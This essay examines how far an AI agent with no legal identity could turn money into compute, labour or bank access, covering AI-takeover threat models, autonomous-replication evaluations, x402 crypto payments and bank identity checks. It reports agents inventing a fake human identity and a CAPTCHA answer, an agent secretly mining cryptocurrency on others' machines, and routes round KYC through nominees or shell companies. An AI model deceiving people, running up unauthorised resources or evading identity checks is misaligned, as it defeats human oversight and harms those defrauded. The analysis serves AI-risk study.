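# What money cannot buy for a software agent without legal identity

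## The claim that money can obtain almost anything

A software agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as making payments, as well as producing text. Writers on AI risk have long asked what such an agent could achieve without a body, a job or a vote, and a common answer is that it could buy what it needs. Money can buy computing power, labour, materials and influence, so an agent with enough of it should be able to get most other things. The psychologist James Gibson used the term "affordance" for what an environment makes possible for whoever acts in it. On the view that money can obtain almost anything, it is a universal affordance, a means that gives its holder access to almost every other means.

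The claim depends on convertibility, which is how far, how fast and at what loss money can be turned into a given good, service or power. A rich human in a country with working courts can convert money into a very wide range of goods quickly and at little loss. A software agent may have the same sum, but no law recognises it as someone who can own things, sign a contract or answer for a debt.

### Money as a means to any end

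In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that more space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, so a system that pursues a goal will tend to gather resources unless its designers prevent it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) likewise lists acquiring resources among the aims that serve very different ends. Bostrom added that an AI that was good at productive work could generate wealth and spend it on influence, services and hardware. Some philosophers now build this point into their definition of power. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales defines power as roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, and his first example is acquiring money.

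Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, extended the claim to human labour in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He argued that AI systems no cleverer than people could be dangerous if there were enough of them, even without bodies, because they could earn money and pay humans to do the physical work. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an escaped AI uses money to get both computing power and human help.

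In its strongest form, the claim is that an agent can obtain almost anything through ordinary purchases, without a superweapon or superhuman charm. The agent earns money by ordinary work, or steals it, and rents computers to run more copies of itself, which earn more. It hires people for tasks that need physical work or a human face. No seller has to be deceived about the goods or the price, and each sees only one small, normal order. If one supplier refuses, another will accept for a higher price, so the agent can overcome every obstacle by paying more.

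The evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which later became the independent organisation METR, made part of this loop testable in 2023. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to do all of the following without help:

- earn an income, whether from freelance jobs or from crime online;
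- turn that income, or anything else it holds, into extra computing power;
- copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and supporting software onto new machines, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

The researchers built four agents from GPT-4 and an early Claude model and tested them on twelve tasks that the team judged easier than the full loop. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, and the team concluded that these agents were far from the threshold.

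That result is out of date, since agents have improved enormously since GPT-4, but the set-up of the tests is less dated. The researchers gave the agent an Amazon Web Services account for installing a language model on a rented server, an account with the telephony company Twilio for making a phone call, and an email account and a debit card for a phishing exercise. Their agents often failed to open accounts with web services, and the researchers wanted to see how they handled the other steps. In one run an agent met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and the human overseer ended the browsing session. The tests therefore mostly measured what an agent could do with an account that a human had already opened. Turning money into computing power looks easier for an agent with such an account than for one that has only money.

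Some writers who take the danger seriously also leave open how much an agent could obtain with money. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), lists extra computing power, stolen money and control of automated infrastructure as routes to power. But he calls getting and keeping power "non-trivial", especially at large scale, and notes that a system can beat the best individual humans without beating the best human organisations. In AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Eric Drexler accepts that systems with persistent, unbounded goals would favour acquiring resources, but argues that such goals come from design choices and that high capability does not require them. His argument concerns whether an agent would seek money and leaves open what the money would buy.

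### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea that a clever enough system can simply acquire what it needs. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They divide intelligence into capability, which is a system's own capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power, which is the ability to modify the environment and depends on how people have arranged that environment. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they describe a future in which people and organisations keep most of the control, and a growing share of human work consists of controlling AI.

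The split helps with a puzzle about how to define intelligence. Someone argued to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin must be the most intelligent people in the world. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, Patel concedes that he had in effect defined intelligence as power. A president's power comes largely with the office, and the office exists because other people recognise it.

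Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to saying whether money is a capability or a form of power in *AGI is not a milestone*, a follow-up essay on AI Snake Oil. The essay analyzes a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. It classes proving theorems and writing novels as capabilities. It classes acting on the internet, giving directions to humans and "ordering materials" as power, because people decide whether a system may do these things. By that reasoning a budget is power too, although the passage discusses ordering materials, not the money to pay for them. In a later guide on their renamed newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on AI's power are outside the systems, and should be, so that no system can remove them by improving its own technical design.

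The claim that money can obtain almost anything is a serious objection to the position that outside limits constrain a software agent however capable it is. An agent cannot change a bank's rules by getting better at mathematics, but it might get better at earning money and spend it on things that nobody chose to grant it. If money can buy almost anything, a more capable agent can gain power through the market, and human control over its environment is only as strong as the least selective seller allows. If an agent can buy little with its money, the outside limits hold for rich agents as well as clever ones.

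In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with three of the writers behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress runs away within a few years. All five hold that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, meaning that its behaviour may depart from what its developers intended, and should not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. This agreement covers what people should give an agent, but does not settle what an agent could buy. The two groups disagree about whether controls outside the system will keep working. The *AI 2027* writers expect them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

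### Who answers for the agent

A legal person is a human or organisation that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons, but computer programs are not. Legal identity is the official record, such as a birth registration or an entry in a company register, that others can use to identify the legal person they are dealing with.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, stress that people had to invent records of legal identity. These records spread with trade and cities, as people began dealing with strangers. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE to tax and conscript people. Athens allowed only citizens to own land and use its courts, and a man became a citizen by registering in his father's village unit. Modern states require registration for access to the courts and to many benefits. Firms must also register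 before they can sue and be sued in a state's courts, and without that prospect neither side would have much reason to sign a contract. Hadfield and Koh observe that AI agents currently have no such registration.

A software agent can have a principal, the legal person on whose behalf it acts and whom its actions bind. Under the rules for human agents, a principal is liable only for acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. Hadfield and Koh doubt that these rules will transfer smoothly to software agents. An instruction as general as "go make $1 million" hardly defines the scope of the agent's authority, and few legal regimes hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent.

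Most agents that spend money do so for a known user. The personal agents of 2026 buy through the user's existing accounts, so the user is the shop's customer. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, imagine two such assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way in return for a payment, which it can spend on its user's other requests. The money passes between programs, but each program acts for a person. Hadfield and Koh worry that these "proxy consumers" will choose the wrong goods, and hardly discuss whether shops will serve them.

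An agent working inside a company can do more. It can place orders using the firm's name, credit and licences, and an unpaid supplier can pursue the firm as a legal person. Banks run identity checks on companies, known as "know your customer" checks, which extend to the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the company. An established business can already identify that person. A company formed only to serve an agent is a harder case, because everything then depends on the humans who sign for it.

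The test case for the claim that money can obtain almost anything is an agent that nobody answers for, perhaps because its developer abandoned it, lost control of it or never left a name. The agent cannot open a bank account as itself, but it can control a self-custodied wallet, a cryptocurrency account that whoever holds its secret key can use without going through an institution. The wallet might contain bitcoin or a stablecoin, a token designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. To a seller, the agent is an unidentified buyer, meaning that the seller does not know or cannot establish which legal person is responsible for it.

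Many human buyers are also unidentified, including criminals and people who just value their privacy, and sellers have long experience with them. But these buyers have a legal identity they can reveal when a purchase is worth the exposure, and the agent has none. It can look for a nominee, a person or company that holds assets or signs documents for someone else, but the nominee then has the legal rights, and the agent has only whatever influence it keeps over the nominee.

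### Spheres of exchange and blocked exchanges

Limits on what money can obtain existed long before anyone applied them to machines. *Some Principles of Exchange and Investment among the Tiv* (1955), by the anthropologist Paul Bohannan, who did fieldwork in central Nigeria around 1950, describes an economy with three separate spheres. The Tiv traded food, small livestock, tools and household goods in the market. Cattle, slaves, white cloth, medicines and brass rods belonged to a sphere of prestige. The highest sphere consisted of rights over people, above all over women in marriage. Swapping yams for a pot was routine and carried no moral weight. Bohannan called an exchange between spheres, such as food for brass rods or rods for a marriage, a conversion. A man who traded up won respect, while one who traded down needed a good excuse. Land was outside all three spheres because the Tiv got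 farmland through kinship.

The Tiv case only partly supports the sceptics. Even before colonial rule, brass rods crossed some of the boundaries between the spheres. The British then ended slave dealing, abolished the Tiv's exchange marriages in 1927 and demanded tax in coin. By 1959 Bohannan was reporting that general-purpose money had begun to erode the spheres. Jane Guyer argued in *Marginal Gains* (2004) that the spheres had looked so closed partly because he had left out regional trade, in which people routinely made conversions between them. Such barriers can stay strong for generations and still depend on the institutions that maintain them.

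The political philosopher Michael Walzer applied a similar idea to modern market societies in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), which lists fourteen "blocked exchanges", things that money may not buy in the United States. They include human beings, political office, criminal justice, exemption from jury duty, prizes, divine grace, and love and friendship. Walzer knew that people get round many of these blocks, most obviously through bribery. His list mixes exchanges that are forbidden but possible with exchanges that are impossible. A judge can sell a verdict illegally, and the prohibition adds cost and risk for the buyer. Friendship cannot be bought at any price, because whatever the payment produces is not friendship.

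Tomašev and colleagues consider deliberately creating a new sphere with special currencies for AI agents, partly to shield the ordinary economy from crashes among fast-trading programs. They also recognize that an agent economy with no link to human markets would be useless, so the currency must be exchangeable for ordinary money, under financial regulation and perhaps with human oversight. An agent could have plenty of this currency to spend among other agents and still depend on that exchange for everything else.

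### The steps of a purchase

Whether money can buy something is too coarse a question for an unidentified buyer, because a purchase can fail at several points. Suppose an agent needs a few hundred of the processors that run AI models. All of the following have to hold:

1. Payment accepted. The seller takes the kind of money the agent has, or the agent can exchange it for a kind the seller takes. A distributor that bills by bank transfer may have no use for tokens.
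2. Seller willing. The distributor will deal with a customer it cannot identify. It may refuse because of a legal duty, or out of plain caution.
3. Buyer permitted. The law lets this buyer have these goods. Where that takes a licence, somebody has to be the licence holder.
4. Supply available. The processors exist in that number, and the order does not push their price out of reach. Economists call the change in price that a buyer's own purchases cause its price impact.
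5. Title or performance enforceable. Having paid, the buyer can make the seller deliver, and can keep the goods if someone else takes them. A human customer whose order never arrives can go to court.

The effect of a failure depends on the step where it occurs. An awkward form of payment may add only a fee and a delay, while a missing permit can make a lawful purchase impossible at any price. Where enforcement is weak, the agent may still be able to buy, but it risks paying and receiving nothing. That risk is tolerable for small, repeated orders from a seller with a reputation to protect, and much less so for a single large order. The claim that money can obtain almost anything can therefore hold despite some failures, but only if more money can make up for the resulting losses for most of the goods that matter.

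Money cannot obtain some ends because they are not for sale. For example, an agent can pay for an advertisement and the space to run it, but no one can sell it the readers' belief in what the advertisement says.

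## What an agent can buy from a wallet with no name attached

Some purchases already go through without anyone asking who the buyer is. These are mostly small and digital, and the buyer needs only a self-custodied wallet with money in it.

### How a self-custodied wallet works

To create a self-custodied wallet on Ethereum and similar blockchains, software picks a random 256-bit number as the secret key and computes a public key from it, using arithmetic on an elliptic curve. This takes a fraction of a second, and there is no publicly known practical way to reverse the calculation. A shortened hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of the public key becomes the wallet's address, which works like an account number. To send money, the holder signs the transfer with the secret key. The computers that run the blockchain check that the signature matches the address and that the balance is large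 enough, but they cannot check who or what produced the signature.

A bank account is a contract that the bank can decline, whereas creating a wallet requires no one else's agreement. *The Agent Economy* (2026) treats blockchains as the natural infrastructure for software agents because anything that can generate a pair of keys can take part at once. Gong (2026) draws the same contrast in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*. In ordinary finance, an agent must open an account and pass identity checks before anyone will trade with it, while many blockchain services already deal with addresses that software controls.

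A new wallet is empty, however, and an agent with one still depends on the machines it runs on. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, objects to the common claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. The agent gains automation, because it can pay without waiting for human approval, but whoever runs the servers can still switch it off.

### One payment, step by step

The most widely used way for software to pay from such a wallet is x402, an open protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a status code that the web's designers reserved for payments but that websites hardly ever used.

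Suppose an agent has $50 in USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the company Circle, and wants the text of 2,000 web pages. Firecrawl sells web scraping for $0.01 per query, according to Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*. Levine is a partner at a16z crypto, which invests in the industry. Following Coinbase's description of the protocol, the purchase of one page would go like this:

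1. Request. The agent sends the seller's server an ordinary web request for the page.
2. Payment required. The server replies with the price, the address to pay, and the tokens and blockchains it accepts.
3. Signed transfer. The agent signs an authorisation to move one cent and repeats the request with the signature attached. No money has moved yet.
4. Verification. The server passes the signature to a facilitator, a service that checks payments and submits them to the blockchain.
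5. Settlement. The server fetches the page and asks the facilitator to complete the transfer. The facilitator pays the network fee, known as gas, and the cent moves to the seller.
6. Delivery. The server returns the text and confirms the payment.

The signed authorisation in step 3 is short. A sample in the documentation of Avalanche, another blockchain, consists of the payer's address, the seller's address, an amount, a start time, an expiry time and a number that can be used only once. The amount is 10000, which means one cent because USDC amounts are given in millionths of a dollar. The authorisation expires 65 seconds after it becomes valid.

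All 2,000 pages cost the agent $20. Coinbase processes a seller's first 1,000 payments each month for free and charges $0.001 for each one after that, so the seller would owe at most $2 on this order. Payment cards are too expensive for purchases this small, since the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) puts the minimum card fee at about $0.30, thirty times the price of a page. The purchase also requires no signup, contract or API key (a password that a service issues to a registered customer), according to the blockchain Polygon's documentation.

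Some facilitators screen payments. Coinbase declines those that involve sanctioned or high-risk addresses, and Circle screens both parties before it moves any USDC. They screen addresses, so a new wallet whose money has no suspicious history can pass even if no legal person is behind it.

The buyer carries most of the remaining risk, because it pays before the page arrives and no bank can reverse the transfer. This hardly matters for a one-cent order, since an agent that receives nothing can try another seller, but paying this way for a $5,000 order would be reckless.

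### What is for sale

Most of what sellers offer through x402 is information or computation they can deliver in the same exchange as the payment. Levine lists browser sessions from Browserbase and image generation from Freepik alongside Firecrawl's scraping. StableEnrich resells data from providers such as Apollo, Google Maps and Whitepages for pennies per request, mainly to sales teams whose agents look for leads. Levine bought the data for his article this way, for $0.47 in total. The security company BlockSec sells reports on how risky a cryptocurrency address is, and its *x402 · pay-per-request compliance API* says that calls need no account. Part of the documentation is still only for customers who sign up.

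Outside x402, some hosting companies and domain resellers have long accepted cryptocurrency, and a few ask for little more than an email address. An agent is less sure of keeping these purchases than a page of data, because a server or domain name is a continuing service that the supplier can suspend when it receives a complaint or wants to know who the customer is.

The x402 catalogue also offers less than its size suggests. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined the directory that Coinbase runs for buyers. In June 2026 it had 25,163 listings that accepted payment on Base, the blockchain where most x402 trade takes place. The listings led to only 811 distinct receiving addresses, and two templates had generated more than three quarters of them. The researchers sent a request to each of the 910 web hosts involved, and 474 replied with a working demand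 for payment.

This trade includes few goods that somebody has to ship, register in a buyer's name or supply under a licence. The newer standards for ordinary online shopping do not fill the gap for an agent without a principal. The two best known are designed for agents that act for a user. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, describes both. Google's AP2 lets a shop verify that a user authorised the agent's purchase, and ACP, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets a user complete a purchase inside a conversation with an assistant.

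### How large the trade is

The most quoted figure is the number of payments. The blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis counted over 100 million on Base within about three quarters, up from almost none in mid-2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*. The news site TFTC reported that in April 2026 Coinbase claimed 165 million payments, about 69,000 active agents and $50 million in total value. The average payment was therefore about 30 cents.

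Other analysts tried to exclude payments that were not real purchases. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives only an adjusted value. The table compares the main estimates.

| Estimate | Coverage | Payments | Value before filtering | Value after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | between $0.19 million and $20.3 million |
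| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $25.6 million |
| Visa | x402 since its launch in May 2025 | 109.6 million | not given | $15.0 million |
| Levine | one period of 30 days | not given | about $3 million | $1.6 million |

Levine also cites a Bloomberg report of $24 million for the same 30 days, which is fifteen times his filtered estimate. Bloomberg based that number on figures from the protocol's own website.

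Ling and colleagues explain that the raw counts are unreliable because facilitators pay the gas, so anyone can send money between their own wallets millions of times almost for free. The team estimated that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost the facilitators about $356,000. To find such traffic, the researchers traced where each paying wallet got its money and where the seller's takings went. In 21% of payments, which made up 54% of the value, either a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a group of wallets and never left it. Another 64% of payments went between wallets that shared a source of funds or an improbable pattern in their addresses. The remaining 15% reached someone outside any group the team could identify.

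The operator lnpay is an example from the middle category. A single funder put in $10,000 and gave each of 337 wallets $40 or $50. Those wallets then made 31.6 million payments to the operator's own receiving wallet, which collected $415,765 and sent 98% of it back to the funder.

The lower end of Ling and colleagues' range, $187,861, counts only money paid to services that they could name and that had no detectable link to the payer. It is probably too low, since private services need not appear in a public catalogue. The upper end is generous because it includes every payment between linked wallets that the researchers could not prove to be circular. They kept those payments because a platform that manages wallets for real customers can leave the same traces.

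Even a genuine purchase may not involve an AI agent, because an ordinary script can make the same payment. Hodge looked for wallets that made small payments of varying size, assuming that an agent tries different services while a script repeats one call. The stricter version of the test also required activity over several months, plus either an entry in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller. Wallets that passed accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the filtered value, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. Hodge concedes that the test would miss an agent with only one job.

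Trade has also swung widely. BeInCrypto, citing the data firm Artemis, reported that x402 averaged about 731,000 payments a day in December 2025 and that activity had fallen by more than 92% by February. Payment numbers later recovered, but Cryptopolitan's figures for August 17, 2026 total only about $368,000 across four blockchains, against a record week of just over $10 million the previous November. The average payment was just under four cents. *Polygon Just Overtook Base in the Race for Real AI-Agent Payments*, an article of uncertain origin, gives a much higher estimate of $32 million in genuine trade for part of July alone. That is hard to reconcile with Hodge's total of $52.7 million for more than a year, which includes Polygon.

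None of these estimates separates out agents that nobody is responsible for. The sales teams that use StableEnrich are identifiable businesses, and most other genuine buyers probably have a principal too. Hodge notes that x402 was never designed to answer "Who is responsible for this payment?" The small totals are also weak evidence of what an agent could buy if it tried, because they reflect low demand as well as the small number of sellers.

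### Earning money is harder than spending it

An agent with no principal has to find a source of money. The loop that Kinniment and colleagues described in 2023 started with earning an income, and later tests suggest that earning one is a more serious obstacle than paying for data.

Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an experiment that removed most of the problem of legal identity, because humans had already opened the agent's accounts. The company gave the agent a Mac, a checking account with $250, a virtual Visa card with $100, an email address and a simple iPhone app that was already on sale, and told it to grow the business as much as possible. After 24 hours and 1,129 tool calls, the app had gone from 61 users to 66 with no new revenue, and the balance had fallen from $350 to $250.50. The agent made several sound changes to the code but spent much of the day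 looking for a way to reach customers. Its lack of legal identity therefore cannot have been the only thing keeping it from earning an income.

Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* put two agents in a simulated economy, where another AI model wrote the replies to their searches, emails and commands. Each was told to earn bitcoin or "die" when its budget of text ran out. Neither earned anything. The agent with the larger budget found a platform that offered work and, when asked for its real identity, invented a name, date of birth, address and phone number. It also made up an answer to a CAPTCHA, but the simulator rejected it. Both agents suspected they were in a simulation, so their conduct is a poor guide to what they would do elsewhere. Real platforms might also have reacted differently. CAPTCHAs do still stop some agents in practice, according to an Anthropic study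 of cybersecurity reported in Capelouto's *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (2026).

One agent may have succeeded. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* describes a Japanese project that gave six agents $600 each and no instructions. Five ran out of money, but the sixth, Sami, was reportedly supporting itself through freelance work five months later. This is a brief second-hand report about a single agent, but it is a reason not to treat the other failures as a fixed limit. Those runs were short and few, and newer models may do better.

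An agent could also avoid employers and platforms by selling through x402, since payments go from the buyer's wallet address to the seller's, but demand is low. Ling and colleagues found that 624 of the 811 receiving addresses in Coinbase's directory had ever received a payment, and only 97 had earned $100 or more. The median address among the 624 had taken in $3.96 in its lifetime, too little to pay for the seller's own server.

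Gifts and speculation have brought in more. An agent called Terminal of Truths received a wallet containing a joke cryptocurrency and promoted the coin online, and its holding rose to more than $1 million. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions that case and another in which an agent at Alibaba opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Mining requires computing power but no customer or employer, and the Alibaba agent used computing power that belonged to someone else.

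### The case that a wallet is already dangerous

Marino and Juels argue that access to cryptocurrency creates kinds of harm that access to ordinary money does not, because of how blockchains work. No central institution can halt a transfer between two self-custodied wallets, no one can reverse it afterwards, and the addresses carry no names. A smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain, can also hold money and pay it out automatically when set conditions are met, so two parties can trade without trusting each other.

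In their main example, a person tells an agent to increase its holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Investigators may be unable to remove the contract or trace the agent, and victims have nobody to sue. The agent needs only victims who will send money to an address, as many people already do for human fraudsters. It can run the scheme without a landlord, employer or supplier.

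An agent can cause harm by collecting money even if it can buy little with it, which is the best reason to take the wallet seriously despite the tiny volume of x402 trade. Mistakes are costly too. Marino and Juels describe one agent that meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000, and another that an attacker tricked into handing over $100,000.

They go further and propose that developers treat the mere ability to use cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability, and that evaluators test for it before release. Because cryptocurrency is so easily exchanged for goods and services, they write, acquiring it is "virtually indistinguishable" from acquiring resources in general. The evidence on x402 does not support that claim. An agent with a wallet can buy scraped pages, images and risk reports today, but these are far from a warehouse of processors or a staff.

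A further objection, in line with the survey on cryptocurrency and AI, is that an operator can still shut the agent down. Marino and Juels answer that developers can now run agents on decentralised networks, where no single company controls the machines. That weakens the objection only for an agent that can run there and keep paying for it. The remedies Marino and Juels propose include kill switches for smart contracts that agents create and fraud detection adapted to agents' behaviour.

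Marino and Juels also accept that authorities keep some control at exchanges and other points where cryptocurrency meets the rest of the economy, and that stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens. But they consider these controls unreliable, because some exchanges enforce identity checks poorly and criminals still launder money through stablecoins.

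## Identity checks at banks, exchanges and stablecoin issuers

An agent has to turn its tokens into bank money to pay a supplier by bank transfer. Banks open accounts only after an identity check, and most large economies now require cryptocurrency exchanges to run similar checks.

### Opening an account

The American procedure is typical. Under a 2003 rule based on the USA PATRIOT Act, a bank must form a "reasonable belief" that it knows the true identity of each customer. A later rule, in force since 2018, added the humans behind companies. Together with sanctions law, these rules produce roughly the following sequence:

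1. Collection. The bank asks for a name, a date of birth, an address and an identification number. For an American this is a taxpayer number, while a foreigner can give a passport number.
2. Verification. The bank compares the answers with evidence from someone other than the applicant, such as a government photo ID or a credit bureau's records. Online, the applicant often photographs the ID and takes a selfie, and software compares the faces.
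3. Beneficial owner. If the applicant is a company, the bank identifies and verifies every human who owns 25% or more of it, plus one human with significant responsibility for running it.
4. Sanctions screening. The bank compares the names with lists of people and organisations it may not deal with. The US Treasury's list also contains cryptocurrency addresses.
5. Monitoring. Once the account is open, the bank watches whether the activity fits what it knows about the customer. It can ask where money came from, report its suspicions to the government or close the account.

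*Business Banking Account for an LLC* (Arvanaghi, 2026) lists the paperwork a small American company needs to open an account. The bank asks for the letter with the company's tax number, the state's formation document, an operating agreement showing who owns the company and who may sign for it, a photo ID for each signer, a business email address and the details of the beneficial owners. If three founders own 40%, 35% and 25%, all three have to declare themselves as beneficial owners. If another company is the owner, the bank traces the ownership up to individual people.

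An agent with no principal fails at the first step because it has no date of birth or taxpayer number. If it applies through a company, it fails at the third step instead. The 25% test can identify no one, for example when ten people each own a tenth, but the bank must still identify one human who runs the company. The Internal Revenue Service also requires nearly every company that applies for a tax number to name an individual as its "responsible party". Sanctions screening is a further problem because, although the agent's own name is on no list, the bank cannot rule out that a sanctioned person controls it.

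### Why correct answers would not be enough

If a bank let the agent answer in its own terms, the agent could give its model's name, the model's release date, the address of the data centre where it runs and its wallet address. These answers might all be true, and the bank might be able to check every one.

The agent would still not be a customer. Under the American rule, a customer is a "person" that opens an account. A software agent falls outside the legal definition of a person, which includes individuals, corporations, partnerships, trusts and "all entities cognizable as legal personalities".

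The definition reflects the fact that a deposit is a debt the bank owes to the account holder. The law does not allow a software agent to be owed anything, and if the agent overdrew the account, the bank would have nobody to sue. Gong describes the same division in financial markets generally, where software can take over the operational work of a transaction but the legal principal remains a human or an institution. Better technical identification of the agent would not remove its need for either a principal or a change in the law.

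An agent could also invent a human identity, as one did in Inverted Passion's simulation. Human impostors sometimes get past banks, so a capable agent might too. But the bank could close the account as soon as it noticed something suspicious in its monitoring, and the agent could not come forward to claim the balance.

### "Bank accounts for AI agents"

Several companies nevertheless advertised bank accounts for agents in 2026. In April the American financial technology company Meow, whose chief executive is Arvanaghi, announced a platform on which AI agents could open and manage business accounts "on behalf of users". The Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* (2026) reported that an agent could complete every step, including the identity checks.

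Arvanaghi's own description contradicts that report. The agent signs up with a business email address, reads the confirmation code in the inbox and submits the company's details. It must then send the human owner a link from Plaid, an identity verification company. The human enters a Social Security number, photographs a driving licence and takes a selfie, which takes about five minutes. Meow issues the agent an access key only after Plaid has confirmed the human's identity. Arvanaghi writes that this step needs a human "by design, not by limitation". Meow is not a bank and relies on a partner, Grasshopper Bank, for the accounts.

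The account therefore belongs to a company, and the verified person is the company's owner. By default the agent can read balances and prepare payments, but the owner must approve each payment. Meow enforces this limit through the key's permissions, so an agent fooled by a forged invoice still cannot send a wire on its own. The owner can also switch on full autonomy, which lets the agent pay without approval, and can cancel the key at any time.

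An agent with full autonomy has much of the practical power of a company treasurer after an identity check that takes one person five minutes. The check establishes that the owner exists and has agreed to the account, but not that the owner understands or directs what the agent does with it. A cooperative human, or a shell company with such a human behind it, could therefore be very useful to an agent.

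The payments company Ant International, based in Singapore, introduced a similar product in September. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026), an AI agent can "hold" this business account. Ant checks the agent's identity and monitors its activity in real time, and the business can step in. Ant also covers all losses when a malicious prompt tricks the agent or when the agent misreads an instruction, which requires that there be a business to compensate.

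Ant's service for consumers is more clearly a form of delegation. Alipay+'s *Future-proofing wallets for agentic commerce* describes how users link an agent to their own wallet once and decide what it may buy, where and for how much. Each payment uses a one-time credential, so the agent never handles the user's real payment details. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that companies should delegate spending in the same way. The finance department would keep the money in one place and authorize agents to spend some of it, so the agents would have no money of their own.

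### Banks and "know your agent"

An agent acting for a verified customer can still be refused access to a bank account. In October 2026 the largest American banks restricted AI agents' access to customer accounts, according to International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026). The dispute over access began after Meta launched its assistant Muse, which can make payments through a wallet run by Stripe. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would limit access "because you don't want rogue agents and there could be thousands of them".

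The users of these agents had already passed the banks' checks, so a missing legal identity cannot explain the restrictions. Dimon cites security as the reason. Banks also have a commercial motive, because an agent can move a customer's savings elsewhere in search of better interest rates. Investors had sold bank shares over the prospect of agents helping consumers find cheaper providers.

Gorelov, in *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, describes some of the practical difficulties. A customer might tell an assistant to move everything above $2,000 from her current account into savings every day. The bank's fraud detection, built around human habits, can misclassify these automatic transfers. If the assistant makes a mistake, the bank may not be liable, because the customer authorised the assistant to act.

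Gorelov proposes adding a second check to the existing one. The bank would establish where an agent comes from and who owns it, confirm that the customer agreed to its permissions, and monitor it continuously. He also says that money laundering and sanctions law might already require banks to link every agent to a verified customer.

The payment networks are working on the same idea. In September Ant International (2026) announced a "know your agent" plan with Visa and Mastercard. The companies would tie each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or business, certify it against security requirements, and monitor its transactions. So far the three have agreed to work towards common principles, and each network will still decide for itself which agents to accept.

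The most detailed proposal is in GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026). GLEIF, the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, oversees a worldwide system of identification codes for companies and other organisations. It proposes an "Agent Mandate Credential", a digital document that an authorised human issues to an agent. GLEIF's example is a company's finance director who wants an agent to exchange currencies:

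1. The company has a verified identifier, and the finance director has a credential that proves her role there.
2. She issues the agent a mandate that states what it may do, up to what amount, with whom and until when.
3. The agent finds a good moment to exchange currency and sends its payment provider the instruction together with the whole chain of credentials.
4. The provider checks each link, confirms that she has not revoked the mandate and compares the transaction with its limits.
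5. Separate software screens for sanctions and applies other rules that may have changed since she issued the mandate.

Payment providers still have no standard way to receive and check such a chain, and there is no established way to prove that the software making a payment is still the version that the finance director authorised. GLEIF also leaves open whether an agent may pass its mandate on to other agents. GLEIF has an obvious interest in a solution that uses its own codes, but one of its reasons does not depend on them. An agent is a changing combination of models, data and programs, so a permanent identity for it is hard to define. For now, GLEIF considers it more practical to establish who controls an agent and what it may do.

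GLEIF also discusses a draft internet standard that gives agents identities and credentials separate from those of their users. Such a credential would let a seller recognise an agent it had dealt with before, which could help the agent build a reputation, but a bank would still have no one to whom it could owe a deposit. The schemes that tie agents to verified customers would make things harder for an agent with no principal, because a bank or shop could immediately see that the link was missing and refuse the agent.

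### How cryptocurrency postpones the check

A self-custodied wallet avoids the identity check because financial identity rules generally apply to firms that handle other people's money.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards for identity checks. Banks and exchanges may not keep anonymous accounts. They must verify their customers and, for a company, identify the natural persons who control it. Exchanges must also send the names of the payer and recipient with larger transfers, a requirement known as the "travel rule". A transfer between two self-custodied wallets involves no exchange that could carry out these steps.

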